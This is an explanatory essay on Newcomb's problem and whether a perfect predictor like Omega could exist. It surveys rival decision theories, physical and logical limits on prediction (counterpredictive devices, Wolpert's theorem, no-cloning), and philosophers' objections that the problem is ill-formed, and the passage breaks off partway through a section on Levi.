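# Can a perfect predictor exist? Omega, zero probabilities and the use of impossible cases in decision theory

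## Newcomb's problem, Omega and what "impossible" could mean

Decision theory is the study of how a person, or any other agent, ought to choose given what that agent believes and wants. Decision theorists test rival rules of choice on invented cases. In many of the best-known cases, a being usually called Omega predicts what someone will do and acts on the prediction before the person chooses. According to *Perfect Predictor*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, writers use the name Omega both for a very reliable predictor and for a perfect one, which is certain to be right. Critics have long objected that a perfect predictor could not exist, and some conclude that we can learn nothing about real decisions from these cases.

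### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the oldest of these cases, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Someone faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Omega has already predicted the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty otherwise. The person knows all of this, and nobody can change the contents now.

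| | Omega predicted one-boxing: opaque box full | Omega predicted two-boxing: opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 (cannot happen with a perfect predictor) |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 (cannot happen with a perfect predictor) | $1,000 |

Details vary between tellings. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that in Nozick's original, both boxes were opaque and the predictor's accuracy had no number. Nozick asked only for "enormous confidence" in the being, which would "almost certainly" be right, so a predictor that cannot err is a stricter version of his. He also specified that if the being expects someone to choose at random, say by tossing a coin, it leaves the million-dollar box empty, which closes a loophole.

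Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the conditions of the problem. The predictor belongs to the physical world and does not see the future. The chooser has ample time to think after the money is in place, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction. The accuracy, R, is the probability that the prediction is right given the act chosen, and it is the same for both acts. High overall accuracy does not guarantee this last condition. In a town where nearly everyone one-boxes, a predictor that always guessed "one box" would be right about nearly everyone but wrong about every two-boxer.

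The case for one-boxing is that people who do it almost always find the million, while people who take both boxes almost always leave with $1,000. The case for two-boxing is that the million is either there or not. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Because two-boxing is better either way, decision theorists say that it dominates. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, printed Nozick's assessment of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the puzzle. Eighty-nine of them would take one box and 37 would take both. Many one-boxers thought their opponents were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this was too simple, since a convinced two-boxer fully expects to go home with $1,000 and still thinks it best to take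 both boxes. Neal still finds no consensus 57 years after the problem first appeared in print.

### Two rules for choosing

Each argument has a general rule behind it. The one-boxer's rule needs the notion of conditional probability, which textbooks usually define by the ratio formula:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than zero.

Suppose a chooser thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and gives probability 0.45 to "I take one box and it is full". The probability that the box is full, given that she takes one, is then 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9. If she instead gives probability zero to taking one box, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003), argues that the ratio is for this reason not an adequate analysis of conditional probability, and mathematicians have proposed more than one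 way to repair it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. One takes each possible state of the world S, multiplies the value of its outcome by the probability of S given the act, and adds up:

EDT value of A = sum over S of P(S given A) × value(A and S).

With money standing in for value and R at 0.9, the results are:

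- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

A follower of EDT takes one box, and would do so at any accuracy above 0.5005.

Nozick thought that a rule of this kind mistakes evidence for influence, and he gave an example. A man knows that his father is one of two men, only one of whom carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son would enjoy an academic life somewhat more than a career in baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball on the grounds that becoming a scholar would be a sign of having the gene. The son's choice of career can be evidence of who his father was, but it can't change that.

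Causal decision theory (CDT) takes this lesson as its starting point. It is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces to Robert Stalnaker, the probability of a state given the act gives way to the probability of a "would" statement:

CDT value of A = sum over S of P(if A were done, S would hold) × value(A and S).

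Omega fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before the choice, so CDT uses the same probability, p, that the box is full when it evaluates either act. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is always $1,000 more. Omega's accuracy, R, affects these values only through p. If R is 0.9 and the chooser thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, she should set p at 0.5, and CDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. If she is sure she will take both boxes, p falls to 0.1 and the values fall to $100,000 and $101,000, so she takes both boxes in either case.

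When R reaches 1, the predictor is perfect, and EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. Some theorists think this ends the argument, since the choice is now between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia, following Howard Sobel, calls that an oversimplification, because the one-boxer is certain of a million and would still have done better by taking both boxes. But doing better would mean getting $1,001,000, so the causal theorist's complaint against one-boxing rests on an outcome that cannot occur with a perfect predictor. This is one reason the standing of impossible cases matters even to people with no interest in whether Omega exists.

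Two newer theories change what the agent is choosing. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), ranks whole policies, which map every possible observation to an act. In McAllister's formal statement, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), the agent calculates each policy's expected utility before taking any observation into account, picks the best policy, and then does what it prescribes for the actual observation. Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Its rule is to choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled, including by a predictor. An FDT agent one-boxes because, when she imagines acting differently, she imagines Omega's prediction differing to match.

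### Two further cases

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He promises a passing stranger a large reward, payable on arrival, for a ride home. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would not pay. The stranger knows it too, and drives on. People now call this case Parfit's Hitchhiker, and usually give it higher stakes. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the traveller is dying, the fare is $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Agents who follow CDT or EDT would refuse to pay once in the city, because they would already have been rescued and paying would only lose them money, so the driver leaves them to die. FDT agents survive because they would pay.

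Counterfactual mugging comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Omega, whom the chooser knows to be honest, says that it tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone it predicted would hand over the $100 on tails. The offer will never be repeated. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference entry, describes CDT and EDT as inconsistent over time here, because their followers refuse when Omega asks but would have seen the value of agreeing in advance. A follower of UDT pays. If the coin lands heads, Omega has to work out what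 someone would have done on tails, even though tails never happened.

### Four complaints about Omega

In seventeen of the 148 letters, the correspondents refused the puzzle altogether. Thirteen said its conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four said the predictor's existence leads to a logical contradiction. These are different objections, and later critics have added others. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, made the milder remark that Newcomb's problem describes a situation that "never has faced and never will face any real person". That doesn't make the situation impossible, since many possible things never happen. People who call Omega impossible tend to mean one of four stronger things.

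People who call Omega impossible may mean that it would break the laws of physics. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, wrote to Gardner that the being would have to foresee every light signal due to reach the chooser's eyes before the choice, which would require something faster than light. If the room is sealed, according to Fredericks and John Ball of the Harvard College Observatory, the problem reduces to that of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts molecules in defiance of thermodynamics. The Alignment Forum's entry mentions a quantum version, in which the uncertainty principle forbids perfect prediction. None of these objections implies that the description of Omega is incoherent. A ship that travels faster than light also breaks physical law, but novelists describe such ships without contradicting themselves.

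A separate and more serious objection is that the situation is contradictory, in which case no universe could contain it, whatever its laws. Some of Gardner's correspondents argued that if a being can predict decisions with near certainty, nobody is free, and that without freedom there are no choices, whereas the puzzle assumes that the person makes one. J. L. Mackie held in 1977, in a passage Neal quotes, that no conceivable situation meets everything people naturally take the problem to specify. Parfit's Hitchhiker gives a more technical version of the objection. If the driver is a perfect predictor and the traveller would never pay, he never reaches town, so it is unclear what the driver predicts when she predicts how he will behave there. The Alignment Forum's entry calls the situation contradictory and adds that, in standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction.

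Even someone who grants that Omega is lawful and coherent could deny that anyone could have good reason to believe in it. José Luis Bermúdez, also quoted by Neal, challenged defenders of the problem to explain convincingly how a rational person could come to hold the conditional probabilities it requires. Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them in light of evidence, can express this worry in terms of priors, the probabilities one gives hypotheses before considering the evidence at hand. If the prior for Omega is low enough, fraud or delusion will remain the better explanation of anything a person might see or hear. A commenter on Nesov's post applied this point to a version in which Omega demands killings instead of cash, arguing that the listener is more likely to have gone mad than Omega is to have made such an offer. Another replied that, by that reasoning, madness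 is more likely than meeting Omega at all.

The remaining complaint is about arithmetic. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, observes that decision theory needs probabilities for states of the world conditional on every act open to the agent, but the ratio formula gives none for an act of probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an EDT agent who is already certain that she will one-box. Two-boxing then has probability zero, so she cannot calculate its value and one-boxes by default. Had she been equally certain of two-boxing, she would have two-boxed, whatever she believed about the predictor. A perfect predictor adds more zeros. "I took one box and it was empty" has probability zero in the limit case, and so does "I reached town and did not pay" when the driver cannot be wrong, so the ratio formula gives no probabilities conditional on either. Events of probability zero need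 not be strange. For example, a dart lands on some exact point of the board, although on the usual mathematical model every exact point had probability zero beforehand. Finding Omega incredible does not cause the problem either, because someone who puts the chance of ever meeting Omega at one in a trillion can still condition on the meeting without dividing by zero.

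## The view that logic or physics rules out a perfect predictor

A box has a red light and a green light. Somebody types in a prediction of which light it will flash next, and the box flashes the other one. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls this a counterpredictive device. Building one takes no unusual physics, since a few lines of code can take in a 0 or a 1 and print the other digit. The program will run in a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and the state of things at one time fix everything that happens later. Yet the box seems to defeat any predictor, Omega included, that has to type in its forecast.

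Suppose the predictor knows every detail of the box's wiring. If it types "green", the box flashes red, and if it types "red", the box flashes green. A bystander who watches it type can say correctly which light will come on, but the predictor's own forecast is one of the causes of the flash. To get the flash right, the predictor would have to predict its own forecast, revise it, and then revise it again. Ismael points out that more data, time or computing power would not help, because the forecast always reaches the box before the box acts.

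A predictor that fails this test is fallible, which is not contradictory. The contradiction appears only if someone insists that the predictor cannot fail even when it enters its forecast and the box works properly. Ismael compares the case with a time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather before his father's conception. Philosophers can tell that story consistently if something always stops him, such as a jammed gun or a slip on a banana peel. For a predictor to be perfect, a similar accident would have to break the box whenever the predictor had to type in a forecast, and nothing in ordinary physics ensures that such accidents happen.

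### Keeping the prediction secret

In Newcomb's problem, however, the opaque box hides Omega's prediction, so the chooser cannot deliberately contradict it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the same answer to paradoxes of prediction in general in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. A predictor can seal its written forecast in an envelope for the person to open after choosing. To rule out a later swap, it can instead use a cryptographic commitment, publishing a scrambled forecast that nobody can read without a key and that no key will unscramble into a different forecast. The predictor releases the key once the person has acted. Nothing in logic prevents such forecasts from being right every time.

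Michael Scriven had tried to close this escape route decades earlier. Karl Popper had argued in 1950 that even classical physics sets limits to prediction, and Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, looked for a similar limit in psychology. He began with forecasts that defeat themselves, such as George Gallup's forecast that Dewey would win the American presidency. People defeat such a forecast by understanding it and reacting to it, and Scriven noticed that they can do this even if nobody announces it. An insurance agent who turns down a bad driver without saying why still reveals that he expects another accident, and the driver may then take more care and prove him wrong.

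In Scriven's main case, the forecast is secret but the chooser works it out for himself. Scriven called a person "contrapredictive" if that person values escaping prediction more than the gap between his best and worst options. In Newcomb's problem, the gap between one-boxing as predicted and two-boxing as predicted is $999,000, so a contrapredictive chooser would have to value surprising Omega at more than that. Suppose that such a chooser knows all the information the predictor is using and has time to calculate what it implies about his choice. If it implies that he will do A, he realises that the predictor expects A and does something else. The information therefore either contained a falsehood or implied nothing about his choice. As Scriven put it, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Secrecy doesn't help the predictor in this case because there was never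 a sound prediction to hide.

He allowed exceptions. A predictor may guess correctly by luck, and the argument would not apply to a crystal ball that simply showed the future, because such a ball uses no information. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem, as Neal specifies it, belongs to the physical world and does not see the future, so the crystal ball exception does not cover it.

Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. (David Lewis later became one of the best-known defenders of two-boxing.) They agreed that a double bluff would not save the predictor, because however many times it reverses its forecast, the chooser can work out the final one and violate it. But they objected that Scriven had assumed, without noticing, that the predictor and the chooser could both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. They could find no reason to believe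 this. The predictor's failure is interesting only if it had enough power to finish its calculation, and the chooser can defy the predictor only if he has enough to repeat that calculation. Since each has to calculate what the other will calculate, the power each needs grows with the power the other has.

Without that premise, either only the predictor finishes calculating, in which case the chooser never learns the forecast and it comes true, or the predictor cannot finish and has to guess. Scriven could try giving the chooser unlimited time, but then the predictor should have it too, and both would calculate for ever unless his premise is true after all. Lewis and Richardson granted that for every possible predictor, some possible chooser could evade it, but Scriven needed a single chooser who could evade every possible predictor.

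This exchange favours Omega in the usual stories. A person with an hour to think can't repeat the calculations of a vastly more capable being, so she can't find out what it predicted and do the opposite. But Lewis and Richardson's concession still means that a predictor working from information could perhaps be perfect about human beings, but not about every possible chooser. Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, went much further. He denied that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has great powers of prediction, and held that no evidence could ever establish its proficiency.

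### Transparent boxes

In some versions of Newcomb's problem, the chooser can see what Omega predicted before she chooses. In one, the second box, which may hold the million, is also transparent, and Omega follows the same rule as before. Her policy has to cover both seeing the million and seeing an empty box. She can take one box or both in each case, so there are four possible policies.

| Chooser's policy | If Omega predicts one-boxing, she sees the million and | If Omega predicts two-boxing, she sees an empty box and | Predictions that would come true |
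|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | takes one | takes one | One-boxing only |
| Always take both | takes both | takes both | Two-boxing only |
| Take one if it is full, both if it is empty | takes one | takes both | Either |
| Take both if it is full, one if it is empty | takes both | takes one | Neither |

The chooser in the last row is a human version of the red and green box. Whatever Omega predicts, she makes it false, and she needs no computing power to do so, only the ability to see the boxes and the will to stick to her policy. The policy costs her $1,000 if the second box is empty, because she takes only that box. But a person can certainly adopt it, and a perfect predictor cannot play this game by this rule against someone who has. The third row poses a different problem. Either prediction would come true, so even complete knowledge of the chooser's policy doesn't settle which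 one Omega will make.

A predictor that can't be wrong does lead to a contradiction if the chooser can see the prediction and responds by doing the opposite. Omega could refuse to play with such people. It could also predict only what the chooser would do if she saw the million, although for some choosers that would be a prediction about something that never happens. Newcomb's original problem avoids the contradiction by keeping the second box opaque. In Parfit's Hitchhiker the prediction is less well hidden, because a traveller who finds himself in town can infer that the driver expected him to pay.

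### Wolpert's theorem

A more general result applies even when nobody sees the prediction. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces and the positions of all the bodies in nature, and could therefore predict the entire future with certainty. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert used very little mathematics to prove that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong.

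Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, and let u be any one of them. Wolpert describes a device by two functions of u. The first, X(u), is the device's setting, which includes the question, the data and the program. The second, Y(u), is its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. Let F be any claim, with F(u) equal to +1 in the histories where it is true and −1 in the others. The device "infers" F if one setting guarantees the right answer to "Is F true?" and another guarantees the right answer to "Is F false?". A setting guarantees the right answer if the device answers correctly in every possible history in which it has that setting.

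Wolpert's theorem is that for every device there is some F that it does not infer. To find one, let F be true exactly when the device answers no:

F(u) = −Y(u).

To answer "Is F true?" correctly, the device needs a setting that guarantees Y(u) = F(u). But then Y(u) = −Y(u), and neither +1 nor −1 equals its own negative, so no setting lets the device answer correctly.

The device cannot correctly answer the question "Will you answer no to this?". Wolpert gives a version of this question about the physical world. A computer is asked at noon whether the state of the universe at one o'clock will lie outside a set H. H contains every state that the laws of physics produce at one o'clock from a noon state in which the computer's display shows yes. No program can guarantee that the computer answers correctly, however much time it has to run, and even if somebody loads the correct answer into it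 beforehand. The argument does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any limit on computing power. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, describes his results as extensions of the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars, and calls some of the proofs "almost trivial".

The theorem rules out a device that could answer every question about its own universe, but Omega has to answer only one kind of question, about which boxes people take. A device that must fail on some function need not fail on that one. Wolpert also proved that for any single function there is a device that infers it. "Alice takes one box" counts as such a function because it is true in some histories and false in others, so the theorem allows a device that is always right about Alice. It doesn't follow that anyone could build one, since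 a device in Wolpert's sense is just a pair of functions. Alice becomes a problem only if she makes her choice depend on the device's answer and does the opposite, as the stubborn chooser does with transparent boxes.

Wolpert also proved a theorem that bears on the contest Scriven described. Two devices cannot both infer each other if they are independent, meaning that any setting of one is compatible with any setting of the other. If they could, someone could set the first so that its answer had to equal the second's, and the second so that its answer had to be the opposite of the first's. Because the devices are independent, some possible history would contain both settings, and the two answers there would be both the same and different. If the chooser's reasoning also counts as a device, and is independent of Omega in this sense, then at most one of them can infer the other's conclusion.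 The theorem does not determine which one can, or whether either can. Lewis and Richardson reached much the same position by considering amounts of calculation.

### Could anyone inside the world know enough?

Even if Omega hides its predictions and makes them only about human beings, it still needs a way to know what people will do. People often assume that determinism would provide one, because the past and the laws would fix the future. Ismael argues that it would not, because no part of a universe can learn what it would need to know about the whole.

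Her argument is easiest to follow in Newton's physics. For any list of past events, however long, and an event expected a moment from now, Newton's equations have solutions in which everything on the list happens but the expected event does not, because some object missing from the list gets in the way. To deduce the event, the predictor must add the premise that the list is complete. But observation never establishes that premise, however many facts the predictor collects.

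In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so a predictor can know only about events from which light has had time to reach it. Anything that happens later depends on events in a wider region. Suppose a person will make a choice in an hour. Light covers about 1.08 billion kilometres in that time, farther than the distance from the Sun to Jupiter, so a burst of radiation now crossing that space could reach her before she chooses, even though Omega has had no signal from it. George Fredericks made this point to Gardner about light that has yet to reach the chooser's eyes, and Ismael shows that it holds even if every law of nature is deterministic.

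Omega might still never make a mistake. Hardly anyone's choice between one box and two will depend on an unexpected burst of radiation, and Omega could shield the chooser behind thick walls. But it could not prove before each choice that nothing from outside would interfere, so even if its predictions were always right, they would not have been certain to be right.

The gap would close in one kind of universe. *Strong Determinism* (Chen 2022) considers theories whose laws permit exactly one history of the world. Under ordinary determinism, a predictor needs the laws and the complete state of the universe at some moment. Under strong determinism, the laws would be enough, so Omega could in principle deduce every fundamental fact without observing anything beyond what it took to confirm the laws. Something other than ignorance would then have to prevent Omega from defeating the red and green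 box, perhaps the impossibility of finishing the calculation in time. However, Chen's one realistic example, a version of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, would help Omega less than this suggests. On that interpretation, the world keeps dividing into branches. The laws fix the whole collection of branches, but someone who knew all of them could still be uncertain which one she was in.

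### Chaos, quantum mechanics and copying a brain

A more familiar objection from physics is that tiny causes can have large effects. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting description grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a description of someone's brain grew tenfold every second. Omega would need one more decimal place in all its measurements to predict one second further ahead, and sixty more to predict a minute further ahead. This makes prediction very difficult but not impossible in classical physics, where the next decimal place always exists and nothing forbids measuring it.

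In quantum mechanics, however, a particle does not have an exact position and an exact speed at the same time, so at some point there are no further decimal places to find. On the usual view, even a complete description of a radioactive atom gives only the probability that it will decay within the next minute. Most quantum events in the body presumably don't affect what anyone does. But Aaronson thinks it plausible that chaotic activity in the brain could amplify some of them, such as the opening or closing of a single channel in a nerve cell's membrane, until they affected a decision.

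Aaronson does not regard chance as the real obstacle, however. In an earlier blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, he told a reader that a predictor who knew the quantum state of someone's brain could calculate the probability of each choice, and that Newcomb's problem needs nothing more. He added, half joking, that the predictor might be unable to learn that state without violating the no-cloning theorem. His later essay makes this a serious argument, that the hard part of predicting a person is getting the information out of her.

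The no-cloning theorem states that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The usual proof starts with a machine that makes perfect copies of state A and of state B. Quantum theory also allows blends of the two, called superpositions, and requires any machine given a blend to produce the corresponding blend of its outputs for A and B. Given a blend of A and B, the machine therefore produces a blend of "two As" and "two Bs". It has failed to copy the blend, because two copies of the blend would also contain the combinations "A with B" and "B with A".

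Measuring the state first does not solve this problem, because a measurement yields only part of the information and disturbs the rest. Physicists can transfer an unknown quantum state from one place to another, but only by destroying the original. If Omega used this method, it would have a perfect model of the chooser, but the original chooser would no longer exist to be offered the boxes.

How much this matters depends on how brains work. A computer is made of quantum particles, but its files can be copied without limit because it stores each bit in a way that tiny disturbances do not affect. If people's choices depend only on comparably robust facts, such as which nerve cells connect to which and how strongly, then a good enough scanner could collect everything Omega needs without harming the person. No scanner could do so if choices sometimes depend on amplified quantum details. Aaronson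 treats whether they do as an open empirical question, and the no-cloning theorem does not settle it.

He had also argued in the blog post that a single choice can draw on almost anything in a person's mind. His imaginary chooser remembers a camp counsellor and some hidden candy bars, counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. To be sure of that decision, a predictor would need to know the childhood memory. Several of his readers were not persuaded. One thought that Omega might need to predict only a small part of the brain, and another doubted that people can base a decision on any aspect of their experience they like. They have a point about typical choosers, most of whom will not count letters, but a perfect predictor must also be right about any who do.

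A related worry is that a predictor could not foresee a choice based on an idea that nobody has had before. Constructor Theory, the website of a research programme in physics, says that new knowledge is unpredictable only in the sense that nobody can have it before somebody creates it. On this view, a perfect predictor remains possible.

### People who toss coins

Someone who wants to beat Omega could let a quantum coin decide. On the usual view, nothing in the past determines its result. Scriven recommended such randomisers to people who cannot work out what others expect of them. With two options, they cut a predictor's chance of success to one half. Lewis and Richardson commented that this makes a person as unpredictable as anything else in physics, but no more so.

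Nozick stipulates that players who randomise find the million-dollar box empty, so Omega needs to foresee only that a player will toss a coin. If she tosses a fair coin, she gets nothing half the time and $1,000 the other half, an average of $500. The rule removes any profit from tossing coins and lets Omega keep a perfect record, because Omega never forecasts how the coin lands.

Aaronson proposed a gentler rule. Let p be the probability that the chooser takes one box. Omega works out p and puts in the million with that same probability, using a random process of its own. The chooser then finds the million and takes one box with probability p², finds it and takes both with probability p(1 − p), and takes both when the second box is empty with probability (1 − p)². In the remaining case she takes one empty box and gets nothing. Her expected payoff is

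$1,000,000p² + $1,001,000p(1 − p) + $1,000(1 − p)² = $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p).

This rises with p, so she does best by one-boxing without a coin (p = 1). A fair coin gives her $500,500 on average.

The two rules treat a slight tendency to randomise very differently. If a quantum device makes someone one-box 999 times in a thousand, she can expect $999,001 under Aaronson's rule but only $1 under Nozick's. The rules also differ in how far Omega remains a perfect predictor. Under Aaronson's rule, if she one-boxes with probability p, Omega's forecast matches her act with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is one half for a fair coin. Aaronson accepted this and replied that Omega doesn't need to be right every time for one-boxing to be the better policy.

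His rule assumes that there is a p for Omega to find. In the later essay he explores what he calls Knightian freedom, a physical unpredictability that would prevent anyone from knowing even the odds in advance. It would come from facts about the universe's initial conditions that no one can learn beforehand without disturbing them. He offers this as speculation, but if human choices have this freedom, Omega could not calculate the p that his rule requires.

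## The view that the problem is ill-formed or leaves no choice to make

Several philosophers hold that even if somebody built Omega, Newcomb's problem would still make no sense, or would give nobody a choice. They object to how the problem is described, so better brain scanners would not resolve the objection.

### Mackie's search for an explanation

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, asked how the predictor could have been right about everyone who has played so far. He took the possible explanations in turn and worked out what a sensible player would do if each were true.

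Some explanations make it right to take one box. The seer might always put the money in the closed box and remove it through a hidden trapdoor when a player reaches for both. The player's choice might cause the prediction backwards in time. Or the same person might play many rounds, with the seer learning from each choice what to predict in the next. In all these cases taking both boxes causes the player to lose money, so one-boxers and two-boxers would agree. But the original story excludes these cases, because it describes a single game in which the choice does not affect the box's contents.

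Other explanations leave the player with nothing to decide. Perhaps the seer fills the box or not as he pleases, then hypnotises the player into making the matching choice. The player would gain by taking both boxes if he could, but he can only do what the hypnotist wants. Or perhaps the seer has an infallible science of psychology. In that case, the player's character has already settled what he will do, and according to Neal, Mackie thought it "idle" to ask what he should do. The player might have profited if he had earlier become the sort of person who takes one box. Mackie remarked that it would be even better to become someone who fooled the seer by intending to take one box and changing his mind at the last minute, if anyone could do so.

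The remaining explanations are luck and methods that sometimes fail. If the seer has only been lucky, his record is no evidence about the next game, and the player should take both boxes. Mackie gave the same advice if the seer uses hypnosis that a player can occasionally break free of, or psychology that a player can occasionally fool. He found no explanation on which the whole story was true and both arguments kept their force, and he concluded that the situation "simply cannot occur".

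Mackie's treatment of fallible psychology is the weak part of his argument. Nozick asked only for a being that was almost certainly right. Suppose a seer uses psychology to predict correctly for about nine in ten one-boxers and nine in ten two-boxers. The money is already in place, nobody cheats, and players can change their minds. A follower of EDT would take one box, and Mackie would take both. Mackie is then choosing two boxes in a possible case, not showing that the case is impossible. His list of possibilities may also be incomplete. Neal reports that Bermúdez, who shares much of Mackie's scepticism, was not convinced that it covered every conceivable one.

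Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, argues against Mackie that a God who knows the future could be the predictor without backward causation. On Craig's account, the choice makes the proposition "she will take one box" true, and God knows it because he knows all true propositions. The choice does not cause God's belief, since the link between a proposition and what makes it true is semantic rather than causal. Even if Craig is right, he has not found a case in which the arguments for taking one box and for taking both keep their force, because he agrees with Nozick that one should simply take one box if the predictor sees the choice itself.

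Only Mackie's claim about the infallible psychologist survives, and it holds only if a choice that someone's character has already settled is not a choice.

### A regress in "how many boxes you will take"

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, make a more radical claim, that nobody even understands the problem. Their argument goes like this:

1. A chooser who has no belief that the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. She should obviously take both boxes, so she is not yet facing Newcomb's problem.
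2. To face it, she must believe that the predictor has made a prediction of how many boxes she will take.
3. How many she will take in what circumstances? Not those of step 1, where the answer is trivial. It must be how many she will take when she believes that the predictor has made a prediction of how many boxes she will take.
4. That longer phrase ends in the same words, so the same question comes up again. Each answer gives a longer phrase with the same ending.
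5. The regress stops only if "how many boxes she will take" simply means "two". But then she believes that the predictor expects two boxes and has left the opaque box empty, and taking both is again trivially right.

Maitzen and Wilson conclude that a full description of the problem would be infinitely long and that no human being could understand it. Their conclusion does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, its method or the amount of money.

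Descriptions of this kind are common in ordinary life. A caterer tells the guests at a wedding that she has guessed how many of them will order the fish, and has cooked accordingly. Her guess concerns how many will order it when they know that she has made that guess. The guests understand her, although the reasoning of step 4 implies that nobody could. She means how many will order it tonight, and they can tell which evening that is without a complete list of everyone's beliefs. Omega's prediction can likewise concern what Alice does in a certain room at noon on Tuesday. Maitzen and Wilson reject the answer "those circumstances" because they think it leaves open which circumstances these are, but a time and a place are enough to identify them.

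Step 5 has a separate fault. Someone can believe that a detective has named the murderer without believing that he has named the butler, even if the butler did it. Similarly, Alice can believe that Omega has predicted how many boxes she will take without believing that it predicted two, even if she will take two. The phrase can therefore have a plain meaning without making the answer trivial.

The argument also implies that nobody understands a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Maitzen and Wilson accept this, though it counts heavily against their argument. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Maitzen and Wilson hold that a rational player would cooperate only if she believed that her opponent would, so one player's payoff depends on what the other believes about what she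 believes, and so on forever. They exempt the repeated game, because a player can open by cooperating and then copy her opponent's last move without believing anything about the future. They think that a one-shot game in which defection was trivially right would hardly deserve to be called a dilemma. Yet many theorists do think defection is plainly right in that game, and they still find it interesting because two rational players end up worse off than two irrational ones.

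Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, agrees that the problem comes from self-reference but thinks the circularity is intelligible. Maitzen and Wilson had compared the problem to the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which on one standard view expresses nothing. Slezak replies that the Liar is a paradox only because people understand it. In his reconstruction of Newcomb's problem, the chooser does the opposite of whatever the demon predicts, and the demon predicts whatever she does, so she does the opposite of what she does.

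A perfect predictor cannot coexist with a chooser who always defies its prediction, but nothing in Newcomb's problem makes the chooser do this. A one-boxer hopes that the predictor has foreseen her choice correctly, and a convinced two-boxer takes both boxes whatever it predicted. Slezak has described a counterpredictive device, but it needs to know the prediction before it can defy it.

Self-reference may still require some care. *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman 1999) proposes a rule for rational agents, modelled on the logic of truth, that blocks paradoxical reasoning about oneself, and applies it to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem. Such a rule would be pointless if nobody could follow the reasoning it blocks. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) also defends the problem's legitimacy against Slezak and against Maitzen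 and Wilson. Maitzen and Wilson find a second regress in the conditional probabilities that EDT uses.

### Right about whom?

In 1975, Isaac Levi made the more modest complaint that the story leaves out something the chooser needs to know. As Neal explains it, Levi took "highly accurate" to describe the predictor's record over everyone who plays, and a predictor can have such a record while always being wrong about one kind of player.

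Suppose that 10,000 people have played and 9,900 of them took both boxes. Here are two predictors, each of which was right 9,900 times.

| | Predictor that always says "two" | Predictor equally good with both kinds of player |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 9,900 two-boxers | 9,900 times | 9,801 times |
| Right about the 100 one-boxers | 0 times | 99 times |
| Right overall | 99% | 99% |
| Average winnings from one box | $0 | $990,000 |
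| Average winnings from two boxes | $1,000 | $11,000 |

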